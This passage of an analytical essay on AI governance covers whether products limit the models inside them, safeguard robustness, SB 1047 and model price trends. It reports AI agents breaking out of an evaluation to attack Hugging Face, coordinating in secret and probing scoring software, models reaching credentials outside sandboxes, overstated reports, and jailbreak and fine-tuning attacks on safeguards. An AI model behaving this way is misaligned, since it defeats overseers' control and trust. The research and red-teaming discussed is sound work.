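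The personal computer is the best comparison among ordinary tools, because its software also lets users benefit from other people's skill. Someone who can't do accounts can buy a program that does them. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the history of computing as a ladder on which each rung reduces the effort needed to get a computer to do a new task. They see machine learning and language models as further rungs, so on this view a language model differs from a spreadsheet only in degree.

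A difference of degree can still matter for safety. When few people have the skill to do something harmful, that scarcity protects everyone else, and a tool that supplies the skill removes some of that protection. A general model can supply it without anyone first writing a program for the harmful task, which an ordinary computer would require.

Ng answers that advice is only a small part of doing anything difficult. ChatGPT will tell a user how to win an Olympic medal, but winning one remains very hard. Most of the biologists he consulted seemed to think that making a bioweapon would be hard even with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise stress the steps that come after reading, such as obtaining materials and growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself. These replies have merit, but their strength depends on how much of the difficulty lies in knowledge and how much in materials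 and practice. That proportion varies from one harm to another; writing malicious code, for example, needs no laboratory. The proportion also changes as models improve, and Ng's biologists were judging the models of 2023.

The skill objection also bears on whether a model has a purpose of its own. A model is most like a motor before a developer refines it, when it only predicts missing words. But Howard notes that very few products use such a "base model". The fine-tuned model that a customer buys has tendencies that somebody chose to give it, even if it has no single purpose.

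### Safeguards that work best in the model

In May 2024, two months after Narayanan and Kapoor's first essay, Cullen O'Keefe, who writes on AI and law, published a reply called *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He thinks some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it. In his view, deciding where a measure belongs takes skill and care, and blanket statements that rule out either level don't help.

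Narayanan and Kapoor's own exceptions support him. They want models to refuse to produce sexual images of children, because such content is wrong however it is used. They first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but reclassified them as a typical case of missing context after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person consented. They still think refusing to make any nude images is a worthwhile tradeoff for many developers, unlike refusing to write any emails.

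This correction shows that missing context doesn't settle where a safeguard should go. What matters is the price of refusing a whole class of requests. Suppose a share p of the requests in a class are harmful. Let H be the average harm from fulfilling one of these, B the average benefit from fulfilling a legitimate one, and e the fraction of the harm that refusal would really prevent, given that some people will get around it or go elsewhere. Refusing the whole class is worthwhile when

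e × p × H > (1 − p) × B.

For emails, p is tiny and legitimate use is enormous, so the model should write them. For sexual images of children, p is 1 and nothing is lost by refusing. Advice on growing dangerous viruses is harder to judge, because nearly everyone who asks may be a legitimate researcher, but H could be so large that refusal is still justified. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a model has as little information about the biologist's intentions as about the email writer's. But the possible harm from a virus is far greater, so we can't use the phishing example to settle whether a model should give that advice.

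They regard training a model to refuse as inherently brittle, though they accept that it can deter casual wrongdoers. The position paper *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should go beyond making a model well behaved and set hard limits on what it may do, even when users deliberately try to get around them. One layer of the proposed scheme controls the training data. If this kept a dangerous skill out of a model altogether, the protection would survive a change of harness, which a filter outside the model would not. It might even survive the release of the weights, unless somebody trained the skill back in.

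Narayanan and Kapoor oppose removing skills that have both good and bad uses. A model that can't find flaws in software is no help to the people defending a hospital's network, while a determined attacker can train his own model. This objection is stronger for cybersecurity, where defenders need the same skill as attackers, than for pathogen design.

Engineers who assess real motors take a position between Ng's and his critics'. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) write that traditional safety engineering judges a product in the setting where people will use it. A humanoid robot in a care home must limit its force when it touches frail residents, while in a factory the most important protection may be a way to disable it before maintenance. One of the three advised on a flat electric motor for cars, which could be fitted at each wheel, on the rear axle and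 at each front wheel, or only at the back. To assess the motor alone, engineers had to consider every arrangement, which was harder than assessing one particular car.

Ng can take this as support, since it confirms that a component's safety depends heavily on its use. But the automotive industry has not given up on assessing components separately, since its international safety standard allows engineers to assess an element "out of context". Shared components are also worth examining because, if many products run on the same model, one flaw can make all of them fail in the same way, and the developer may be the only party able to correct it everywhere.

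### Watching a service and letting go of the weights

A developer that runs its own model and lets customers reach it over the internet has some control over later use, unlike a knife maker, because it receives every request and can suspend an account. Narayanan and Kapoor count this as a notable possible advantage of closed models. They think it is much easier to identify misuse afterwards than to build a model that recognises it at once. An investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account and may also have evidence from an actual attack, such as a disinformation campaign that used the model's text. The fear of losing an account or going to prison may also deter misuse.

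They therefore suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. The duty would apply to a company that runs a general model even before anyone has built an application on it. This fits Howard's proposal to regulate deployment better than it fits Ng's line between applications and technology.

A developer that has released its weights has no such control, and here the motor comparison is accurate. But the developer chose to give up that control, and it is odd for someone to escape a duty by making it impossible to perform. Defenders of open models can reply that releasing them has public benefits, including independent safety research and competition with large companies. They can also say that a release matters only to the extent that it adds to the risk from what people can already do. These are serious reasons to permit many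 releases, but they depend on weighing benefits against risks, so they allow a different answer for a more dangerous model.

Foresight is also a matter of degree. A developer cannot predict each customer's plans, but it can test whether its model helps with kinds of misuse, such as breaking into computer networks. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend such tests as an early warning for defenders. They also point out that developers have a reason not to run them, because a company that discovers its model is good at hacking, and has no way to prevent that use, must admit that it is knowingly releasing a hacking tool.

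A principle that ties responsibility to foresight would reward developers for not looking for risks if it held them responsible only for what they actually foresaw. A better version would hold them responsible for harms that a careful developer would have foreseen and could have prevented with reasonable effort. Under that version, the premises excuse only those developers of general models that took reasonable care or could have done nothing useful.

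The Foundation for American Innovation's verdict on the hacker is compatible with this, because the hacker may be fully to blame for the attack while someone else is to blame for carelessness that made it easier. A law lecturer who commented beneath Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made the related point that people can misuse planes and drugs, but regulators still require both to be safe in ordinary use. Ng would regulate planes and drugs too, since they are products with stated purposes, but the example does show that makers still have duties even when others might misuse what they make.

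Narayanan and Kapoor still think developers have a moral responsibility to bear some of the social costs of harmful uses, because developers profit from the beneficial ones. But they call the allocation of legal liability for misuse "extremely messy" and say the law has no way to enforce this moral responsibility.

### When the tool chooses the steps

An agent is a system in which a model works towards a goal over many steps and chooses the actions itself. Someone using a knife decides on each cut, but someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight may learn only later which websites it visited and what it agreed to on his behalf. If one of those steps harms somebody, it makes little sense to hold the user solely responsible, because he neither chose the step nor expected it.

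In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor treat the risk that an AI system will take instructions too literally as a problem of deployment. They give the example of a robot that is told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and might break traffic laws or steal to do so. They expect its owners to shut it down and have it redesigned long before anyone trusts such a system with important decisions. Organisations can also limit an agent's access and keep people in charge of consequential choices, much as they already do with financial controls.

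Limits on access are sensible and don't require anyone to understand the model. But the paperclip example supports the tool argument less than it is meant to. The shopkeeper's loss results from how the robot chooses its actions, which only the integrator or developer can redesign, not the user. As a system selects more of its own steps, the ability to prevent harm moves from the user back towards the integrator and developer, and under the fourth premise, responsibility moves with it.

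A wider dispute is about whether outside controls are enough. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people can keep AI under control without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects this, along with their claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that superintelligence is a confused idea. The question of responsibility already arises today, whatever a superintelligent system could do, because the person who gave an agent a task may not have chosen the harmful act.

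### Senate Bill 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047, backed mainly by Senator Scott Wiener, tested the tool argument politically in 2024 by proposing duties for developers of the largest models. An early version applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ mathematical operations, which the Foundation for American Innovation estimated was at least ten times the figure for any model then in use. That version also covered models with similar general capability, and the think tank feared that regulators could interpret the wording broadly enough to include much smaller developers.

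*A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) describes the bill that the legislature passed in late August. It would have required developers to publish and follow written safety protocols, undergo annual outside audits, and be able to shut down models within their control. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care not to cause or enable catastrophic harms, such as the creation of biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure.

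Opponents applied the tool argument to these duties individually. Ng objected that developers could not ensure that their models would never be used to do $500 million of damage, one of the bill's thresholds for serious harm. The Foundation for American Innovation said that only the maker of a closed model could comply with the shutdown rule in the early draft. The final wording, as Kohler and Klaus report it, seems to answer this objection by limiting the rule to copies within the developer's control, which excludes those on strangers' computers.

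Howard criticised Wiener's proposal to release the original developer from liability if somebody else fine-tuned its model with more than 25% of the computation used to train it. The altered version of Qwen 2 had needed only a tiny fraction of that, so under the proposal the original developer would have remained responsible for behaviour that somebody else had introduced. Howard's broader complaint, that the bill regulated models when it should have regulated systems, turned out to rest partly on a drafting mistake. He later reported that, according to a legislative committee, the bill's definition of AI had been meant to cover systems.

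Supporters replied that most large developers had already promised to test their models and plan for safety, so the bill only made those promises binding. They said that amendments had largely dealt with the problems for open models. They also thought the danger was close, and Anthropic warned that serious misuse might be one to three years away.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He endorsed its safety aims but wanted a different approach, and he announced new work on guardrails for the deployment of AI. This focus on deployment is close to what Howard had asked for, but it is weak evidence that the tool argument persuaded Newsom, because opponents had also warned about California's competitiveness and about a state interfering in national security.

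The veto also did not free developers from responsibility for what others do with their models. Kohler and Klaus point out that negligence law already requires developers to take reasonable care that their products don't harm other people. They think the bill would mostly have clarified this duty, while also letting the state act before any harm occurred. Without the bill, developers had to judge for themselves what counts as reasonable care and wait to see whether a court agreed.

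The dispute over SB 1047 outlasted the bill. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the dispute brought together sceptics of catastrophic risk, and that many of the scholars among them objected chiefly to a government restricting people on grounds these scholars found unconvincing. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor turned this objection into criteria. They call an intervention more "extraordinary", and so harder to justify, the more it acts on predicted harms, restricts people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses normal lawmaking. SB 1047 would be extraordinary by the first two criteria but not the third, because a legislature debated and passed it.

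Narayanan and Kapoor have long argued that AI's economic effects will be slow because organisations take years to change how they work. In their 2026 essay, they now stress that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to change, and they accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. They would still rather strengthen the defences of schools, hospitals and power grids, because they expect open-weight models to catch up with closed ones within months.

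By then the US government had acted without settling the tool argument. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes how the White House intervened in the deployment of Anthropic's model Mythos, which appeared to have capabilities relevant to national security. Officials had no specific legal authority to block a model and no set threshold for doing so, and Anthropic could in theory have ignored them. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime."

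## The argument that a product's purpose does not limit the model inside it

The US officials who intervened over Mythos were worried about what the model could do, whatever Anthropic intended to sell it for. The argument behind this kind of worry starts with the fact that many products use the same weights. An integrator can add a system prompt or a filter to make some of the model's abilities harder for users to reach, but the model still has those abilities, and the restrictions sometimes fail. So someone who knows only that an airline offers an assistant for rebooking flights doesn't know how much harm people could do with it.

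Korzekwa (2023) gave an early version of this argument in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*. He wrote that many proposals for regulating AI copy the rules for ordinary products, under which a company builds something, tests it, and then either releases it or sends it back for more work. This approach suits car brakes, because a faulty brake line is little danger to the public until the car is on the road. He expected it to fail for advanced AI, partly because tests of a finished system are a poor guide to how it will behave later. He also thought such a system would be hard to confine to one domain, and so could do harm while its developers were still testing it. He accepted that product rules could be useful in combination with others.

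As defined earlier, C(m, A) is the highest success an actor A could get from a model m. Let R(P, A) be the highest success A could get through a particular product P. A company can call P a flight-rebooking assistant without changing either number. Only a restriction that works against A lowers R(P, A), so the argument depends on how well each kind of restriction works.

| Restriction | Who usually controls it | Is the ability still in the weights? |
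|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The integrator | Yes |
| Trained refusal | The developer | Largely |
| Classifier | Whoever hosts the model | Yes |
| Access tier | Whoever hosts the model | Yes |
| Small specialised model | Whoever trains it | No, unless it started as a general model |
| Filtered training data | The developer | Mostly not |

### Instructions and trained refusals

The easiest way to keep an assistant to its task is to tell it what the task is. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, measured how well this works. They were responding to cases in which companies' shopping bots gave customers coding advice. They took public collections of tasks, such as summarising news and solving sums, and chose some for the model to accept. They then used a system prompt to tell the model to answer "I cannot answer that" to everything else.

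They then added four stronger methods to the prompt, one at a time. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of correct answers and refusals. In preference training, it learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Training with "circuit breakers" disrupts the model's internal representation of unwanted requests. A probe is a small separate network that allows or blocks an answer based on the model's internal activity. The table gives the results for Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, when its only permitted subjects were mathematics and programming.

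| Method | Refused its own tasks | Refused unrelated tasks of kinds used in training | Refused unrelated tasks of new kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 16% | 33% | 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0% | 99% | 52% |
| Preference training | 1% | 100% | 78% |
| Circuit breakers | 16% | 100% | 96% |
| Probe | 4% | 100% | 93% |

With only the system prompt, the model answered on average about 70% of the requests it should have turned away, though results varied widely. After supervised fine-tuning, it turned away the kinds of request it had seen in training but still answered about half of the new kinds. The probe did much better on the new kinds, but in a second experiment, where the permitted tasks were mostly classifying and writing text, it turned away 19% of legitimate requests. An integrator can therefore keep an assistant mostly on one subject, but needs more than instructions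 to do this.

These were small models from 2023 and 2024, and the system prompt had a larger effect in a recent comparison. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful requests in seven languages, first through the API without a system prompt and then with the prompt from its consumer app, Claude.ai. With the same weights and without Anthropic's additional safeguards, the prompt raised the share of harmless responses from 94.67% to 99.53%, so harmful responses fell from about one in 19 to one in 213. In longer conversations that tested child safety, appropriate responses rose from 84% to 100%. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 0% to 0.34%.

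A failure rate of one in 213 may be good enough for ordinary users, who aren't trying to get around the restriction, but it can be inadequate against someone with a reason to keep trying. Someone in distress who asks about self-harm needs a safe answer the first time, and in Anthropic's test Fable 5.1 with the system prompt gave one to every such standalone request. But if every harmful request had the same independent 0.47% chance of getting a harmful answer, an attacker who made 200 requests would have a 61% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.9953²⁰⁰). This calculation is only an illustration, because real failures cluster in particular subjects, Anthropic deliberately grades these tests strictly, and a company that monitors its service may close the account first.

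Trained refusals do more than a system prompt, because they stay with the model when another company builds on it. But as Harding and Sharadin argued, these refusals mostly change how often a model tries to do something and leave its ability intact. Developers can see that ability in versions without safeguards. Anthropic keeps such "helpful-only" versions of its models and uses one as an automated attacker when it tests the others.

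More training can also remove refusals. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing safeguards of this kind had rarely survived more than a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. In its experiments, circuit breakers, one such safeguard, soon stopped working even when the new training data was ordinary encyclopaedia text. An integrator who adapts an open-weight model for an innocent purpose could therefore weaken its safeguards without meaning to. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) concludes from such results that it is extremely hard to remove a capability a base model already has.

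### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, are the clearest case of a product being separate from the capabilities of its model. The two have the same weights and differ only in their classifiers and in who may use them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes what each version allows. In the table, an exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software, and Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a test of coding agents.

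| | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct users | Anyone | Vetted organisations, at first only in the United States |
| Finding flaws in source code | Allowed | Allowed |
| Writing exploits | An older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead | Allowed for vetted cyberdefenders |
| Research biology | Opus 5 answers instead | Allowed for vetted life scientists |
| Score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 55.8% | 60.9% |

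In one of Anthropic's tests, the model had to write exploits for known flaws in a version of Firefox with some of its defences removed. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Opus 5. Anthropic published no such scores for Fable 5.1. Fable's classifiers consistently intervened in these evaluations, so its results were nearly identical to those of Opus 4.8. For exploit writing, R(P, A) for a member of the public using Fable is therefore about what an older model can do, although the model inside Fable can do far more.

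The cyber classifier works in two stages. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which examines the exchange. The system uses both verdicts to decide whether to block the conversation. At the launch of the earlier Fable 5, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that the fallback model, Opus 4.8, lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it receives. A user who got past Opus 4.8's refusals would still be dealing with a weaker model.

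Outside testers found these safeguards hard to bypass. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 and never got a working exploit from it alone. In four sessions, its testers did get a working exploit, but a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps, and Anthropic expects that such models could do about as well unaided. An automated attacker from another firm, Gray Swan, obtained useful information on two of 200 harmful or dual-use questions. Anthropic commissioned and published this work itself, and it doesn't claim that the safeguards are impossible to bypass.

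Rathi and Radford are more pessimistic and write that even classifiers "fall to cheap-to-find jailbreaks", or ways around a model's safeguards. But they rely on work from 2025, and the tests of Fable 5.1 are better evidence about it. The four sessions do point to a general weakness, since a classifier checks only what passes through one product and an attacker can use several.

Classifiers interrupt legitimate work more than system prompts do. Fable 5.1 scores five points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, and since the two have the same weights, the safeguards probably explain most of the gap. Anthropic initially tuned Fable 5's safeguards to err on the side of blocking, but has since relaxed them. Its later biology classifiers intervened 85% less often on harmless elementary and medical questions, but still sent research questions to an Opus model.

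Anthropic released the successors in November, and they again share one underlying model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. The number of requests Fable blocked changed considerably over these months, although its stated purpose remained general use.

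Outsiders can also find it hard to tell whether a model lacks an ability or a safeguard is hiding it. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Fable 5 gave deliberately degraded answers to questions about building the most advanced AI. A user who saw only those answers might conclude that the model was bad at the subject.

OpenAI has split GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. In September 2026 it classified Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers and released a public version that refuses advanced cyber requests. The public version's behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what Astra can do for those testers.

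Access tiers like these restrict who can use the model without changing the model itself. They delay legitimate users and sometimes exclude them, as happened to Mythos 5.1's potential users outside the United States. Their protection also depends on how well the company vets its customers and how well those customers guard their accounts.

A product's design can also restrict the model inside it. Claude Security, for example, scans a company's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. It runs on Mythos 5.1, yet Anthropic offers it to every customer of its Claude Enterprise plan, including those it hasn't approved to use Mythos directly. Anthropic evidently trusts the product's narrow form to stop customers from using the model's more dangerous abilities. This supports the view that purpose matters, though here it matters because Anthropic has built it into the product by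 limiting what customers can ask for and receive, which a sentence in the terms of use would not do.

Anthropic based Fable's restrictions on what the underlying model could do, rather than on what Fable was for. It tested the model with the safeguards off and then decided what to block. In its system card, the company describes this kind of test as the most relevant to its risk assessment.

### Models that lack the ability

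The strongest counterexample to the argument is a model that was never general-purpose. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes task-specific models as learning from inputs paired with correct outputs. An airline could, for instance, train one on customer messages labelled "baggage" or "refund" and use it to send each message to the right department. Nobody could get malicious code out of it, because it can only output a label. Evaluators can also test it thoroughly, because they know in advance what kinds of input it will receive and what counts as a correct answer.

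A general model's pre-training gives it an internal representation of language that is useful for many tasks. Wang and colleagues hold that such a model remains general after it is fine-tuned for a single task. Two products with the same narrow purpose can therefore contain models with very different abilities. A model that its seller calls "purpose-built", as Intercom does the ones in Fin, may still have the wider abilities if its training began with a general model.

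Narrow models are easy to test but limited as products. Yunis and colleagues point out that companies use general models for narrow jobs because the jobs require a general understanding of language. A passenger may explain in a roundabout way that her suitcase contains medicine and that she has another flight tomorrow. A model that only sorts messages can send hers to the baggage department, but it can't work out what she needs or discuss it with her. Developers can also train a model from scratch on text from one field, such as science or finance, if enough of it exists. This narrows what the model knows, but it still has to learn the language people use to write about the subject.

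Filtering the training data can keep a model general while leaving out one dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, to test whether filtering could keep out knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, which removed about 8% of the main training set. A milder version ran some of the flagged documents through a classifier and restored those classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

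O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with questions about harmless biology as a proxy for dangerous biology. Multiple-choice tests can be misleading, because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original set. So they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never saw the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

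Filtering also withstood much more fine-tuning than refusal training did. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards withstood. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopaedia text didn't restore the knowledge either. O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps large in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run many more. They expect attackers to have more difficulty assembling good data, which takes expertise and money.

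The main gap in this protection is in the harness. Filtering removed facts from the model but left its ability to use facts from elsewhere, so a filtered model could still answer the questions well when someone supplied a passage that contained the answer. None of the defences in the study withstood a combination of attacks. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the passage with a search tool could read it themselves, so the model adds little in that case. This is reasonable when one passage is enough, but less so when the hard part is combining many passages into a plan.

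They also see an advantage in the gap, because a company that hosts a filtered model could connect it to a database of sensitive research only for users it trusts. The dangerous knowledge would then be in one product but not in the weights, the reverse of the arrangement with Fable and Mythos.

Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, because a document about something harmless may contain a few sensitive sentences. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to remove a model's knowledge of it without damaging its knowledge of biology, which is closely related. After filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to reducing the computing power by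 a factor of only about 30.

On two medical exams, the filtered model scored at about chance, but it did not get noticeably worse at biology or other subjects. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering became more effective as models got larger. This is encouraging for developers of large models, although the trend comes from models far smaller than those companies now sell.

Some developers filter dangerous material out of their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had published precise details of what it removed or how well this worked. Filtering works for knowledge that comes from a small, identifiable part of the training text. Other researchers have found it less reliable against toxic language, which a model can produce without specialised facts. Cybersecurity may be harder still, because finding and exploiting flaws takes so many of the same skills as programming.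 Neither study tested whether a developer could remove a model's ability to exploit flaws and keep its ability to program.

### Espionage with a coding tool

Off-topic answers from a shopping bot mostly cost the shop money and embarrass it. Anthropic detected a much more serious case in September 2025, when a group it calls GTG-1002 was using Claude Code, a product for writing software, for espionage. The company's report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), attributes the campaign with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

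Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The operators had given the model a false account of what the work was for. Its reports often overstated what it had found, and some of the login details it reported obtaining didn't work. Anthropic is the main source for these details, so outsiders can't easily check its estimate of how much the model did.

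The intended purpose of Claude Code was little obstacle to the group because attackers and programmers both want a tool that reads unfamiliar code, runs commands and keeps going until something works. The product probably made the group's task easier, since it came with a harness for doing these things. The group would have got much less out of the help window on an airline's website, even if it ran on the same model. Anthropic did stop the campaign, but by monitoring its service and banning the accounts.

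A similar case may have occurred in August 2026. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) mentions that hackers deceived the agent in Cursor, another coding product, and used it to attack seven companies. This is one sentence in a news item about something else, so it adds only a little evidence.

### A break-in during a test

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents whose cyber abilities OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published a brief independent investigation in August. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to work out how the evaluation's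 scoring software operated.

OpenAI was using these agents in a test, which is also a purpose, when they attacked Hugging Face. It wasn't selling them to anyone, and no customer had asked for the attack. The incident is close to what Korzekwa had warned of three years earlier. It also exposes a gap in Ng's proposal to regulate applications and leave the underlying technology alone, because nobody had yet built an application. Howard's proposal would cover the incident because it extends to a laboratory's internal systems.

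More recent figures from Anthropic suggest that developers can train models to behave better in such tests. According to Help Net Security, the company set more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a program from everything else. Most of the tasks had no solution inside the sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside it in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

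This is a large improvement in five months, and it counts against the idea that nobody can keep a capable model within its limits. But Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being evaluated. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use. So Korzekwa's doubt about whether tests of a finished system are reliable still applies, including to the tests that show this improvement.

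### How far a purpose does limit the risk

The tool argument is appealing largely because most people use a product for roughly what its maker intended. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards intervened in under 5% of sessions, which gives this premise some indirect support. However, the figure covers only a few dangerous subjects, so it doesn't include customers who use a shopping bot to fix their code.

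Whether a low rate of misuse is reassuring depends on how the harm is distributed. If each misuse costs the shop a few pence, the total depends on how many customers do it, and the shop can reasonably rely on most of them behaving normally. If one misuse in ten million could disable a hospital's network, how most customers behave hardly matters. GTG-1002 was a single group, while a very large number of people were using Claude Code for its intended purpose.

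Wang and colleagues agree that general models aren't confined to one purpose, but they think this is a reason to regulate uses instead of models. The same model can screen job applicants, where the concern is discrimination, write children's stories, where it is suitable content, and draft legal documents, where it is invented facts and confidentiality. They argue that a rule applied to the model would cover all these uses but couldn't address their different risks, because it would have to rely on technical features such as the model's size, which are poor indicators of most harms.

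This argument is convincing for harms that depend on the setting, as most of Wang and colleagues' examples do. It is less convincing for an ability such as writing exploits, which is dangerous in many settings and which Anthropic measured directly in the model rather than inferring it from the model's size. Wang and colleagues partly allow for such cases. They would accept technical measures in regulation if legislators used them sparingly, and they want regulators to look at the whole chain of events that leads to a harm, which may include the model.

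A product's purpose is therefore some guide to its risk, because it influences which tools the integrator connects and who is likely to use the product. A company can also build the purpose into the product, as Anthropic did with Claude Security, and a task-specific model has no wider abilities to misuse.

The argument holds only as a claim about upper limits. When a product contains a general model, its stated purpose doesn't limit R(P, A). Restrictions can, and they seem to limit most people who use Fable 5.1 to write exploits to something close to what an older model could do. But finding the limit for a determined attacker requires testing the restrictions against people who are trying to get past them. An airline assessing the risk of its rebooking assistant would learn more from those tests, and from the results of the same model with its safeguards off, than from the supplier's description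 of the assistant's purpose.

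## Which model capabilities have become commodities

An airline that wants a rebooking assistant can choose among hundreds of models. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) counted 374 paid models on one marketplace alone, OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many suppliers. If most of these models would serve the airline equally well, it is buying a commodity, like wheat or copper.

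A good is a commodity to the extent that buyers can switch supplier without losing anything they care about, many suppliers offer it, and competition keeps its price close to the cost of providing it. These conditions make more sense when applied to a capability than to a whole model. Claude Fable 5.2 can summarise an email, as can nearly every model on the market, but it can also finish long programming jobs that most of them cannot.

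Three processes that people often treat as one can each happen without the others: a fixed capability gets cheaper, followers catch up with leaders, and suppliers become interchangeable. A company with no rivals could cut its costs and pass on some of the saving, which would make a capability cheaper but not a commodity. A follower could match the leader's test scores and win no customers because switching is too much trouble. Suppliers can be interchangeable while the price rises, as often happens with oil.

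### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

The most familiar price comparison comes from Stanford University's AI Index 2025. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that the price of a model at the level of GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. That is a 286-fold fall in 23 months, or about 19-fold a year. According to Libnanews' *Costs of AI*, this level meant a score of 64.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the $0.07 model was Google's small Gemini-1.5-Flash-8B. The comparison therefore has only two points, which are the prices of different products that passed the same test.

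Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, did the same for many levels of performance on six benchmarks. The price per token fell by a median of about 50-fold a year, with rates for individual levels ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold. The fastest falls were the most recent, and Epoch AI was less sure that those would continue.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running a benchmark, so a model that needs more tokens to reach the same score counts as more expensive. It found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

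In September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI published *The Plunging Price of Thought*, which also counts the tokens a model uses. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, Emberson and Roodman identified the cheapest model available at each date that could reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. The cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, OpenAI's o3 answered hard science questions at an average of $0.30 each, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna got the same score for $0.0004 each.

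*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower decline in prices. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores, and estimated that the market-wide price per token for models of equal capability fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Individual models' own prices fell by only 7% a year, because sellers rarely reprice old models and most of the improvement comes from new models that cost about as much as the ones they surpass.

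To see how much the choice of estimate matters, take a job that costs $1,000 today and apply each rate for two years.

| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly fall | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, same model kept | Posted price per token | 7% | About $870 |
| Zhu, equal capability | Posted price per token, whole market | 40% | About $360 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, slow end | Cost of a benchmark score | 5-fold | $40 |
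| Gundlach and colleagues, fast end | Cost of a benchmark score | 10-fold | $10 |
| Emberson and Roodman | Lowest cost of a benchmark score | 13-fold | About $6 |
| Epoch AI, median | Price per token at a benchmark score | 50-fold | $0.40 |

The per-token rows hold the number of tokens per job constant. Much of the remaining difference comes from whether the buyer switches models. An airline that keeps the same model for two years saves very little, while one that always moves to the cheapest model good enough for the job could save nearly all of what it first paid. Emberson and Roodman acknowledge that their figures overstate what real customers save, because customers don't switch constantly.

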